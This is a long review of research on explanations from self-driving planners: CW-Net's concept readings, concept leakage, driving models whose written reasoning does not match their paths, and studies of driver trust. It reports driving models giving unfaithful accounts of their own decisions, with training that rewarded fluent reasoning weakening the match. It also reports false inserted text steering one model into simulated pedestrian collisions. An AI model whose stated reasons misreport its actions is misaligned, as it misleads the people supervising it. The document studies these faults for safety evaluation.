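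Here the driver would be right to conclude that the car stopped because of that concept. But if the number had been 2.4 for both paths and another concept had made the difference, the screen would still show 92% for the first concept, even though it had no influence on the choice. A high reading shows only that the planner has put the scene in a category. To know whether that category determined the choice, the driver would also need the readings for the rejected paths.

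Low readings have a similar problem. In the preprint's equations, R′ uses the raw numbers, but the driver sees percentages. Raw numbers of −5 and −8 become 0.7% and 0.03%, which look the same on a screen, yet a difference of 3 could easily decide between two paths. A reading near zero is therefore a reason to suspect that a concept played no part, but not proof. A known worry about concept-based methods in general is that the numbers may also carry information their labels don't mention.

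For these reasons, some of the faithfulness the engineers built into the planner doesn't reach the person reading the screen, though the display can still be useful.

### Driving performance and concept accuracy

The engineers first tested the original planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark for driving software. The simulations were closed-loop, meaning the planner's decisions determined where the simulated car went next. The planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at setting off from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%.

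*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, describes the comparison as one against top driving algorithms. In the preprint, the 1% figure compares the planner with and without CW-Net, which is the comparison that matters for the claim that adding explanations doesn't worsen driving. Because the figure is an average over many scenes, a difference of less than 1% could still hide different choices in a few rare and dangerous ones.

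The concept readings were much weaker. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54% on data held back from training. On that data, the classifier detected a concept in 77% of the scenes that contained it (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). The F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is low when either is low, was 0.31.

The F1 score for "Close to cyclist" was 0.00, which means that the classifier made either no correct detections or so few relative to its errors that the score rounded to zero.

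A label can correctly give the planner's reason for braking even when it is wrong about the road. But a driver glancing at a screen may well take "Approaching stopped vehicle" as a description of the road, and at 23% precision, that description is usually wrong.

The published version may have a better classifier. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each with several labels, and that this lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The 80 hours in the preprint refers to the driving from which the original planner learned. The Rundown notes that the published supplement still shows errors in concept classification.

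### The car that stopped near parked cars

The engineers used Lab2Car, which runs an experimental planner on a real vehicle, for the road tests. Three people sat in the car. An experienced safety driver engaged the self-driving mode, watched it, and took over if it became unsafe. A support engineer ran CW-Net and set destinations, and a researcher directed the tests. The screen showed a map with the objects that perception had detected, the planned path in green, and the concept percentages.

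All the tests in the preprint took place on a closed course or a private lot. Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas, but according to The Rundown, a person drove manually during the public-road recordings for the later user study.

In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high reading for "Close to another vehicle", and cars were parked beside the route. To test whether the parked cars were the cause, the driver took manual control and moved the car further from them. The reading fell, and the car began to move by itself.

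The engineers then compared this reading with the car's speed across all their tests. They fitted a line to the two to find the reading at which the car should stand still. That value accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this episode.

This case is the weakest of the three as evidence about CW-Net, because the car was running a variant of it. According to a footnote in the preprint, the variant's classifier ran in parallel with the planner, so the concept readings did not feed into the choice of path. "Close to another vehicle" reflected what the planner's encoders had detected in the scene, but it was not a step in the decision, so the argument for faithfulness by design doesn't apply.

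The remaining evidence is the correlation and the driver's test. The correlation could run the other way, since the scene description includes the car's own state and a car standing in a car park is usually close to other vehicles. The driver's test is better evidence, but moving the car by hand changes its angle and its position relative to the zone as well as its distance from the parked cars. It also gives a fresh start to a planner that is weak at setting off. The parked cars are still the most likely explanation, but moving them while leaving the test car where it was would have given stronger evidence.

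### The traffic cone

At another spot the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. So the team removed the cone and repeated the test, and the car still stopped at the same place.

To check that it was the same stop, the engineers compared the traces from the two runs after stretching them in time so that they lined up. The distance was 1.12 for the concept reading and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of over 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the tests, the car also tended to slow down when the concept reading rose above 50%.

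This is a much better experiment than the one with the parked cars, because the team changed one thing and left the rest alone. It rules out the cone as the cause of the stop about as firmly as a single test can. It doesn't show directly that the phantom vehicle was the cause, because the team removed the cone without changing the phantom detection. The argument for the phantom vehicle rests on the system's design. In this case the planner did choose its path from the concept numbers, so a false "stopped vehicle" could affect the braking. A direct test would have held the "stopped vehicle" number down and checked whether the car drove on.

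The preprint acknowledges that the reading also doesn't show what triggered the false detection. CW-Net can show a driver that the planner has matched the scene to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not what the match is based on. PW-Net, an earlier method from the same line of work, compares the scene with specific stored examples, which could at least give an engineer something to examine. The preprint suggests combining the two methods. According to Tomov, the researchers eventually fixed the fault.

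A supervisor on an open road could use this explanation even without knowing what triggered it. If she reads "stopped vehicle", looks ahead and sees none, she has good reason to think the car is braking for nothing. The safety driver, who had only the braking to go on, wrongly concluded that the cone had caused it. That mistake is serious because a driver who believes this will expect the car to drive normally wherever there are no cones.

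### The cyclist the planner ignored

In the third case, which first raised this question, the team ran tests with a cyclist who crossed in front of the car, swayed, or stayed still. Each time, the driver approached the cyclist and then, as instructed, switched on the self-driving mode at whatever speed felt safe. That speed determined how fast the car went afterwards, so it served as a rough behavioral measure of the driver's trust.

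In the first round, the driver took a running start from far back, and the car stopped for the cyclist every time. The "Close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver eventually noticed this and began switching the system on at lower speeds. By the second round, the car was starting from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

The engineers worked out only afterwards that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and so didn't use the detection in its decision. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and the car's built-in, rule-based safety systems overruled it and made the stop, so the driver was right to be cautious.

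The car did detect the cyclist, although MIT News's report that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist" could suggest otherwise. A screen that showed only detections would have shown her in the right place and reassured the driver at the wrong time.

This result is the best evidence so far that a display can reveal a fault that isn't apparent when the car stops well. In response to the reading, the driver chose a lower speed before the next encounter.

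### How much the cyclist reading really told the driver

On held-out data, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.00 for cyclist scenes, meaning it essentially never recognised them correctly. The near-zero reading on the test track would therefore almost certainly have been just as low with a different cyclist, light or approach. The display gave the driver true and important information about the planner in general, but very little about the encounter in front of the car.

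The road test also cannot supply the figure that separated the good display from the poor one in the illustrative calculation, because the planner in the car never accounted for cyclists. If a better planner recognised nine cyclists in ten, its supervisor would want the reading to fall for the one it missed and stay high for the others. CW-Net might do that, but a test in which the signal was always absent cannot show whether it does.

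The preprint's explanations of the failure are not fully consistent. Its description of the test attributes the failure to missing input features, while its conclusion suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss was ineffective. (A focal loss concentrates training on examples the classifier finds hard, which is meant to help with rare categories.) More data or a different loss would not have been enough if the planner received no usable information about cyclists. The cause also matters to drivers, because a classifier that fails for lack of training might show a low reading for cyclists even when the planner does respond to them, perhaps showing the response under another heading such as "Close to another vehicle". The driver's conclusion was correct, but this was established only by the engineers' later analysis.

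Something simpler might have done the same job. An engineer who had seen the 0.00 could have told the driver before the first run that this planner did not recognise cyclists. Another possible clue was the green line on the screen, which showed the planner's chosen path. Perception's detections were on the same map, so the line should have run through or very near the cyclist. The preprint attributes the driver's change of behaviour to the concept reading, but the green line was on the same screen, so it is hard to separate their effects.

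A light that comes on whenever the backup overrides the planner would be even more direct. It needs no classifier, because the safety system itself performs the override. But the light comes on only once the backup acts. A concept reading can in principle show the problem earlier, and can also show it when the backup fails to act.

The before-and-after comparison of the driver's behaviour also has no control. A driver might slow down over repeated tests because the stops felt abrupt, or because a researcher in the car was paying close attention to cyclists. The preprint's explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but it would have been much more convincing if a second driver had done the same runs with the percentages covered.

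### The online study of 120 people

To test whether the explanations would work on more than one driver, the engineers recreated the key events of the three cases for 120 people online. The experimental group saw CW-Net's explanation, while the control group saw a generic one. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had caused the stop.

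On a 7-point scale, the group with CW-Net's explanations gave an average rating of 3.37 (SD 1.63), and the control group gave 5.46 (SD 0.89). The difference is 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large for an experiment of this kind. If the ratings were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the explanation group would agree less with the mistake than one from the control group about 87% of the time.

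People who had seen the explanation gave an average rating only slightly on the disagreeing side of the scale's midpoint of 4, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that 87% of people got the right answer. Ratings in this group also varied more than in the control group. Some people evidently dropped the mistaken belief, while others kept it or were left unsure.

The control group's generic explanation gave people no reason to doubt the driver's belief, whereas CW-Net's explanation offered another possible cause. People usually become less sure of one cause when they are told of another, whether or not the second is true. A third group given a false but equally specific explanation would have shown how much of the effect came from accuracy. Without that group, the study shows that people take CW-Net's explanations seriously, but they might take a wrong one just as seriously.

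### The later studies of prediction and awareness

The studies in the *Nature* version test whether people can tell what the car will do next, which is closer to what a supervisor needs. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, according to The Rundown. The other analysed data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. It measured situational awareness, roughly knowing what is happening around the car and what is about to happen, and compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering.

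The researchers reported that the explanations improved prediction, including for surprising events in the study of 99 people. MIT News calls the improvement significant and says the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas roads.

Predicting behaviour is a better test than rating a belief, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Speed and steering are also a fairer comparison than a generic explanation, since they are real information about the car. But they are a weak baseline for a task involving hazards, because they describe the car's motion, not the road. A list of the objects that perception had detected would have been a stronger baseline, and it would have shown whether people benefit from knowing the planner's reasons or only from being alerted to the stopped vehicle ahead.

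That question is more pressing for the public-road recordings, because a person was driving and the planner's concepts did not cause the car's motion. An explanation such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" can still help someone follow a recording, because it suggests that a sensible driver is about to slow down. But it does so by describing the road, as a passenger's warning would. CW-Net's claimed advantage is that it describes the planner, which matters most when the planner's concepts don't match what is on the road, as happened with the cone and the cyclist.

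### From a test track to a driver in traffic

The three road cases involved very few people, one experimental planner and a few staged situations. The preprint presents them as notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial. Picking the best examples is reasonable for a first demonstration, but they can't show how often the display would help. With a precision of 23%, the screen must also have shown many concepts that did not match the road, and a supervisor would want to know how often these misled the driver or wasted their attention.

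The planner was also unusually well suited to the test. Tomov calls it an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help to explain. A planner with no usable cyclist inputs fails the same way every time, so a driver can notice the pattern over several runs. Faults in a car on sale are more likely to be rare and to depend on the light, the angle or the traffic, so a driver has much less chance to learn what a low reading means.

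According to The Rundown's account of the project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and any production display must avoid distracting them. Reading several percentages, deciding which one matters and looking back at the road could use up the second or so that a driver in town has to intervene. The safety driver on the test track, by contrast, approached the same cyclist repeatedly and had two colleagues in the car to handle everything else.

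None of the studies measured whether explanations led to earlier or better takeovers, or to fewer crashes. The closest measure is the driver's engagement speed in the cyclist tests. MIT News says that a driver with this information could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. That is a fair inference from the cyclist case, though the tests recorded only the slowing down.

For now, the strongest case for CW-Net is as a tool for test teams. Eoin Kenny, the study's lead author, told MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". When the driver's explanation differed from the one on the display, for example, the team could remove the cone to check. An ordinary driver with traffic behind her can't get out and move things around in the road, so she has to decide whether to believe the display without testing it.

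## Whether an explanation states the real cause

Suppose a car slows for a van stopped in its lane while a cyclist rides past the van. The screen reads "Slowing for the cyclist". The message is fluent and matches what the driver sees, so the driver has no reason to doubt it. But if the planner did not factor in the cyclist, the message is false, and the driver will wrongly expect the car to slow for the next cyclist when there is no van.

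An explanation can also give the real cause of the braking and still be wrong about what is on the road. Beside the traffic cone in the Motional road test, the planner probably braked for a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, and the display named that vehicle. A driver can catch this kind of mistake by looking at the road, but she can't catch the false message about the cyclist that way, because the cyclist is really there.

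A faithful explanation states what caused the car's action, even if the car's perception of the road was wrong. A post-hoc explanation comes from a process that did not make the decision, but it can still be correct, just as a passenger can correctly guess why the driver braked.

### Text from outside the driving network

The simplest way to explain a car's behaviour is to add a separate module that generates a sentence from the camera images and the car's motion. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) called such sentences rationalisations. They built a system that produces them and compared it with one that produces "introspective" explanations, which draw on the driving system's internal state.

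The driving network used attention, a set of weights that determine how much each region of the image contributes to steering and acceleration. One introspective text generator worked directly from the regions the driving network had weighted. Another had its own attention map, and training penalised it for differing from the driving network's. The rationalising version had no such penalty. In one clip, the driving network gave weight to the vehicle in front. The introspective versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

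Human judges rated the explanations for 250 clips. They accepted 66.0% of those from the generator with the penalty, 62.4% of those from the generator that shared the driving network's attention, and 64.0% of the rationalisations. The better introspective generator beat the rationalisations by only five clips, too few to show a real difference.

The judges rated whether an explanation was correct for the clip, but nobody tested whether it gave the network's actual reason. The training text had the same limitation. Annotators watched 77 hours of dashcam video and explained the driving as an instructor might, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are rationalisations. Attention is also weak evidence of cause. A region with a high attention weight may have had no effect on the driving, and an earlier method for filtering out such regions removed about 60% of the highlighted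 area.

### Hidden information in a concept layer

CW-Net uses a general design called a concept bottleneck, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes. The decision comes from the concept numbers, but those numbers may not represent what their labels suggest.

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's number carries information that its label doesn't cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raised its score for the correct answer, "male", by storing the name of a basketball team in the number for "young". In a car, the number for "Approaching stopped vehicle" might rise a little on wet roads if that helped the planner match its training data. The driver could then read that the car braked for a stopped vehicle, even though it wouldn't have braked on a dry road.

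*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts, where one concept's number carries extra information about another, from task leakage, which it defines as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another, and Y is the correct decision. Task leakage means the model's number for concept i contains more information about the correct decision than the concept's true label does.

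Leakage doesn't make the decisions worse, so ordinary performance tests can miss it. Testers can look for it by training two simple classifiers to make the same decision, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's concept numbers. If the second classifier does better, the model's numbers contain information beyond those labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a known remedy, which is to round each number to yes or no before the decision.

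CW-Net almost certainly has some leakage. Its labels name a type of scene, and the scene is the same whichever path the planner is considering. If the concept numbers held only the information in the labels, every candidate path would get the same numbers and the planner could not choose between them. Rounding the numbers to yes or no would remove much of the information the planner uses to choose. The extra information may be harmless, such as a measure of how closely each path resembles an approach to a stopped vehicle. But the labels don't guarantee that, so someone has to test it.

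### Driving models that write before they steer

Since 2025, much of the research on explanations has moved to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write a short piece of reasoning and then output a path. A typical example is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". Writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the path follows from it, although that is easy to assume.

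In Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model writes the reasoning, and a separate decoder then plans about six seconds of driving. The decoder receives the encoded images and the car's recent motion as well as the encoded text, so it could plan mostly from the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that in some designs the planned path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

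The model learned to write its reasons from about 700,000 video segments. People labelled some of these, and models such as GPT-5 labelled others. The labellers could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before a decision, which sensibly ruled out events that hadn't happened yet. But they identified the decision from the six seconds that followed. The training text therefore explains somebody else's driving after the fact, and a model can learn to imitate it without learning to report its own reasons.

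Nvidia used a rule-based program to measure agreement between text and path. The program converts the path into basic manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The output scores 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.62 before reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good outputs. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the text's grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the path fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85.

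These figures come from a small version of the model. The last increase is unsurprising because the training rewarded what the score measures, so the fall to 0.53 is more informative. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on tasks other than driving, also found that this kind of training can make stated reasoning less faithful.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, independent researchers Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) labelled 150 outputs of a later model, Alpamayo 1.5, by hand and judged 50 of the stated reasons unreliable. Of those 50, 43 cited something that the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. In 26 of the 100 outputs with reliable reasons, the path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre. About half of all the outputs therefore had a sound reason and a path that matched it. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the model may do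 better on ordinary roads.

A mismatch can still be a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. An automatic monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches, although false alarms were common.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between a model's explanation and its path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model can write a consistent explanation while computing the path in some other way. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

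### Altering the stated reason

Researchers test whether the text affects the path by keeping the images fixed, replacing the text and letting the model plan again. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues ran this test at Uber on Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, an academic model. *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the academic model, had shown selected scenes in which the path followed the stated instruction, and called the method's interpretability "surprising".

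ORION did well on agreement, with text and action compatible at least 74% of the time in every type of scene and at every distance. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text influenced the driving, apparently regardless of its meaning. ORION's words and actions had agreed because both responded to the same images.

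Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, a false report of a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. When a false report described the road as clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. It also crashed in three of four trials with a pedestrian in the middle of the road, but the report had no effect when a stopped car was in its lane. The tests used a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's real-world training data, which probably made the model rely on the text more than it normally would.

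Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recordings of real driving. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to isolate the effect of changing the meaning, and blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average path shift in metres.

| Model | Stated decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
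|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling between written reasoning and planned path weak, since even the largest effect of rewriting is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because the rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about two metres, which can determine whether a car hits a cyclist. The stronger evidence is that removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning altogether changed its path no more than rewording it did. False text can change this model's path, but the model seems to plan much the same path without any text.

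Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the meaning of the text than the released Alpamayo-R1 does, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning can strengthen the link between text and path as well as weaken it, probably depending on what it rewards.

Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had stated, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. This count may be too low because they judged direction by the path's final sideways position. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring paths relative to the lane.

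### Removing the supposed cause

The Motional team removed a traffic cone to see whether the car would still stop. Researchers can do the same on recorded video by erasing the object the model named and running the model again. When Manalu and colleagues did so, the missing object never appeared in the model's new reasoning, but the model's new path did not always match this reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

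*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classes an object as an active cause if removing it from the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because she could affect the car by stepping into the road, and a parked car out of the way is a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about these causes correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate with the accuracy of the paths they planned for altered scenes. A model that explains causes in traffic well may therefore not drive according to them.

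### Does the explanation have to be built in?

Some researchers would say that supervisors can safely use an explanation only if it is built into the decision. The usual reply is that post-hoc explanations are easier to provide and often accurate enough. Developers can add one to an existing car without changing how it drives, whereas writing the reasoning took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needed for each plan. An error in a post-hoc explanation also can't make the car hit a pedestrian, because the explanation doesn't affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a model that acts on its reasoning will also act on mistakes in it.

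An explanation used for supervision needs to be more than often accurate. Suppose a planner takes account of 99 cyclists in 100, and a separate module writes "Slowing for the cyclist" every time the car slows near one. The message is correct 99% of the time, but it also appears when the car slows for some other reason near the cyclist the planner missed, so it can't help the driver notice the fault. Post-hoc explanations like this are good enough for telling passengers why the car is waiting at a red light, but a driver should not use them to decide whether the planner can handle cyclists.

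Building the explanation into the planner doesn't guarantee that it states the real cause either. ORION produces its text before its path, but the meaning of the text had no apparent effect on the path. A concept layer is more likely to state the real cause, because the decision has to pass through it, but leakage can make its labels misleading. Whichever method a developer uses, an intervention test is needed to show that the explanation states the real cause, especially in scenes where the planner makes mistakes.

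When backup braking stops the car, the explanation has to come from the braking system, because even a perfectly faithful account of the planner would not explain the stop. If the planner ignores a cyclist, its faithful explanation might be "Keeping speed, road clear", and the driver would read this while the car was stopping hard.

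## Experiments on how explanations change trust and intervention

An accurate explanation of why the car stopped protects the next cyclist only if it leads the supervisor to step in when the car would fail and to leave it alone when it would cope. Very few experiments have measured whether explanations do this. Most asked people how much they liked or trusted the car, and a few asked how well they understood it. Participants can come to trust the car more and feel better informed without getting better at telling when it is about to make a mistake.

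### The message drivers liked and the message that went with safer driving

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 university students in a driving simulator at Stanford. The students drove the car themselves for about half an hour through city, suburb and motorway, but it braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before the car braked, a voice told a quarter of the students how it was acting ("Car is braking"), a quarter why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a quarter both in one sentence. The remaining quarter heard nothing.

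Students liked the reason on its own best. They rated how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Those who heard a reason, with or without the action, gave it an average of 24.3 points out of 40, against 21.4 from the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues report that the combined message left students the most anxious and annoyed, and the reason alone the least. This second result is less certain, because the averages printed in the paper show the opposite if its description of the scale is correct.

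Students drove most safely with the combined message, which they disliked. Koo and colleagues recorded collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last measure differed between groups. Students who heard just "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for students who heard both parts, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Students who heard just "Obstacle ahead" drove no more safely than those who heard no message.

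Koo and colleagues suggest that people disliked the combined message, even though it went with better driving, because it gave them more to process. "Obstacle ahead" is short and directs attention to the road. The combined message adds a report on the car, so the driver has to take in two things when there is hardly time for one. But it also makes clear both what the car is doing and what the driver should look out for. "Car is braking" alone may suggest that the car has the situation under control, and Koo and colleagues think students who heard it became passive even about steering, which the car was not doing for them.

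There may also be a simpler reason. The liking scale counted anxiety against a message, but a slightly anxious driver may watch the road more closely. If so, messages scored lower for causing the anxiety that helped drivers keep the car in its lane.

The safety result is tentative because each group had only 16 students. Its p-value is about 0.011, or about 0.065 after correcting for six measures. Running over the edge is also a steering error, while the automation only braked. And because the car braked only for real hazards, students never had a reason to overrule it. The experiment shows that the wording of a message can affect how people drive, but it didn't test whether wording helps them catch the automation's mistakes.

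### Reasons given before and after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested in *Look Who's Talking Now* whether the timing of a car's explanations matters. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. On one drive, a voice gave the reason for an action, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road, seven seconds before the car acted. On another, the voice gave the reason within a second after the car acted. On a third, the car asked for permission to act, and on the fourth it gave no explanation.

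People trusted the car more when it gave its reason before acting than on any of the other drives. When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for early and late reasons, the result did not differ significantly from the rating for the drive with no explanation (p = 0.48). They also found no significant difference in anxiety. Asking for permission did not help either, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that announced its reason and went ahead. Each drive had different events, such as a police car approaching on one and a truck stopping abruptly on another, so some of the difference in trust may come from the events.

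Du and colleagues also summarise a 2018 experiment in which Körber and colleagues gave drivers the reason for a takeover request only after the car had made it. Trust did not rise significantly, though drivers felt that they understood the system and the takeovers better. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasons came too late. But unchanged trust might be the right result for a supervisor, because learning why the car couldn't cope gives them no obvious reason to trust it more. The drivers may also have felt that they understood the system without being able to predict what it would do. The later CW-Net studies tested this ability to predict.

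Tone can also change ratings. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person watched one scenario three times, with a bare status message, with a neutral reason, and with the same reason in soothing language. Both kinds of reason raised trust. The neutral wording lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and the soothing wording lowered it by 0.34.

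The wording had similar effects in emergency braking and in the calmer situations. People were no more satisfied with either explanation than with the bare status message, and none of the versions changed their intention to use such a car. Jin and colleagues did not vary whether the car was right to act as it did, so the ratings show that people felt safer but not whether they had good reason to.

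### Wrong explanations for faultless driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people (average age 24) short videos of a simulated automated car. Each person watched nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three, but the explanation, given in both speech and text, was accurate in only one.

In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation gave that reason. The version with the wrong reason attributed the braking to a crossing cyclist, and the version with everything wrong described the car as merging right because of a cyclist. After each video, people rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control in such a situation.

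| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell by roughly 0.6 standard deviations when the explanation gave the wrong reason, and by 0.9 when it also described the wrong action, although the driving was the same. Confidence fell about 0.45 points further when the described action would have caused a crash.

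Whether these viewers made a mistake depends on where the explanation came from. If it accurately reports the planner's reasons, calling a pedestrian a cyclist means that the car misidentified what was in front of it, and it is sensible to trust its driving less, even if this particular stop looked good. If a separate module wrote the explanation, the error may have nothing to do with the driving. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the viewers could not know which case to assume, and most drivers of real cars can't know either.

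Kaufman and colleagues did not include a version without explanations, so their study can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Watching the same clip three times probably made the errors stand out. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles didn't fall over the session, but they became less inclined to agree that they understood why such vehicles make their decisions.

Viewers' willingness to rely on the car depended on the situation as well as the explanation. It was lower where they thought the risk of harm was high, but higher where they thought the driving was difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. Viewers only imagined choosing whether to rely on the car. The car drove well in every video, so relying on it was always the right choice, and anything that raised reliance would have looked like an improvement.

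### Explanations too vague to be wrong

A developer worried by these results could make a car's explanations so vague that nobody can find them wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested how such vague explanations affect passengers. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets each took three rides of about four minutes. On the vague ride, a voice called every pedestrian a "road user", every traffic light a "traffic sign", and everything else that moved, including bicycles, a "vehicle".

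On the other two rides, the voice gave specific explanations. One of the 22 explanations on the first of these rides was wrong, as were 12 of the 24 on the second. The errors included calling a pedestrian a cyclist and reporting a green light as switched off. They did not affect the driving, which was correct on every ride. People rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

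| Average result | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wish to take over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

When half the specific explanations were wrong, people felt less safe and more anxious than when nearly all were right, each by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also pressed the button about three times as often. Their wish to take over was significantly stronger than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than on the ride with one error. Vague explanations had no clear advantage over specific ones that were nearly always right.

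Vague wording hid errors, and some passengers thought the car was more competent as a result. In the preprint of the study, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) quote a participant who was less anxious on the vague ride because the car seemed to have "a better understanding of the surroundings". The car's perception was no better on that ride, but the vague wording gave the participant nothing to check.

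Vague explanations are a serious problem for a supervisor. If every explanation is vague enough, a car that misidentifies half of what it sees sounds the same as one that misidentifies almost nothing. For example, a supervisor who hears "Stopping because a vehicle is crossing" when the vehicle is a bicycle still doesn't know whether the car recognises cyclists.

The experiment doesn't measure how much false comfort vague explanations can create, because Omeiza and colleagues never set the number of errors hidden on the ride with vague explanations. They were also interested in passengers, who have no driving to supervise, and did not let anyone take over. Another participant in the preprint wanted to look at the buildings on the ride with many errors, but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. Having to check like this spoils the ride for a passenger, but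 it is what a supervisor is supposed to do.

### A briefing about the car's limits

*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) describes the only one of these experiments that let the automation fail and scored people on whether they stopped it at the right times. Of the 56 people recruited, 48 finished. Each sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car, held an emergency-stop button, and rode twice around a model of the University of Warwick campus. Each ride had five hazards, including a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction, a roundabout where the car sped up instead of braking, and traffic lights in fog or rain.

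Twenty-one people rode in a car that could handle only one of the five hazards, and another 12 rode in one that could handle four. Before their second ride, these 33 people heard a briefing on their car's limits and the reasons for them, such as a cheap camera that works poorly in fog. The other 15 rode in both cars without a briefing. Everyone earned one point for each second of automated driving and 200 for a necessary stop. They lost 200 points for a needless stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

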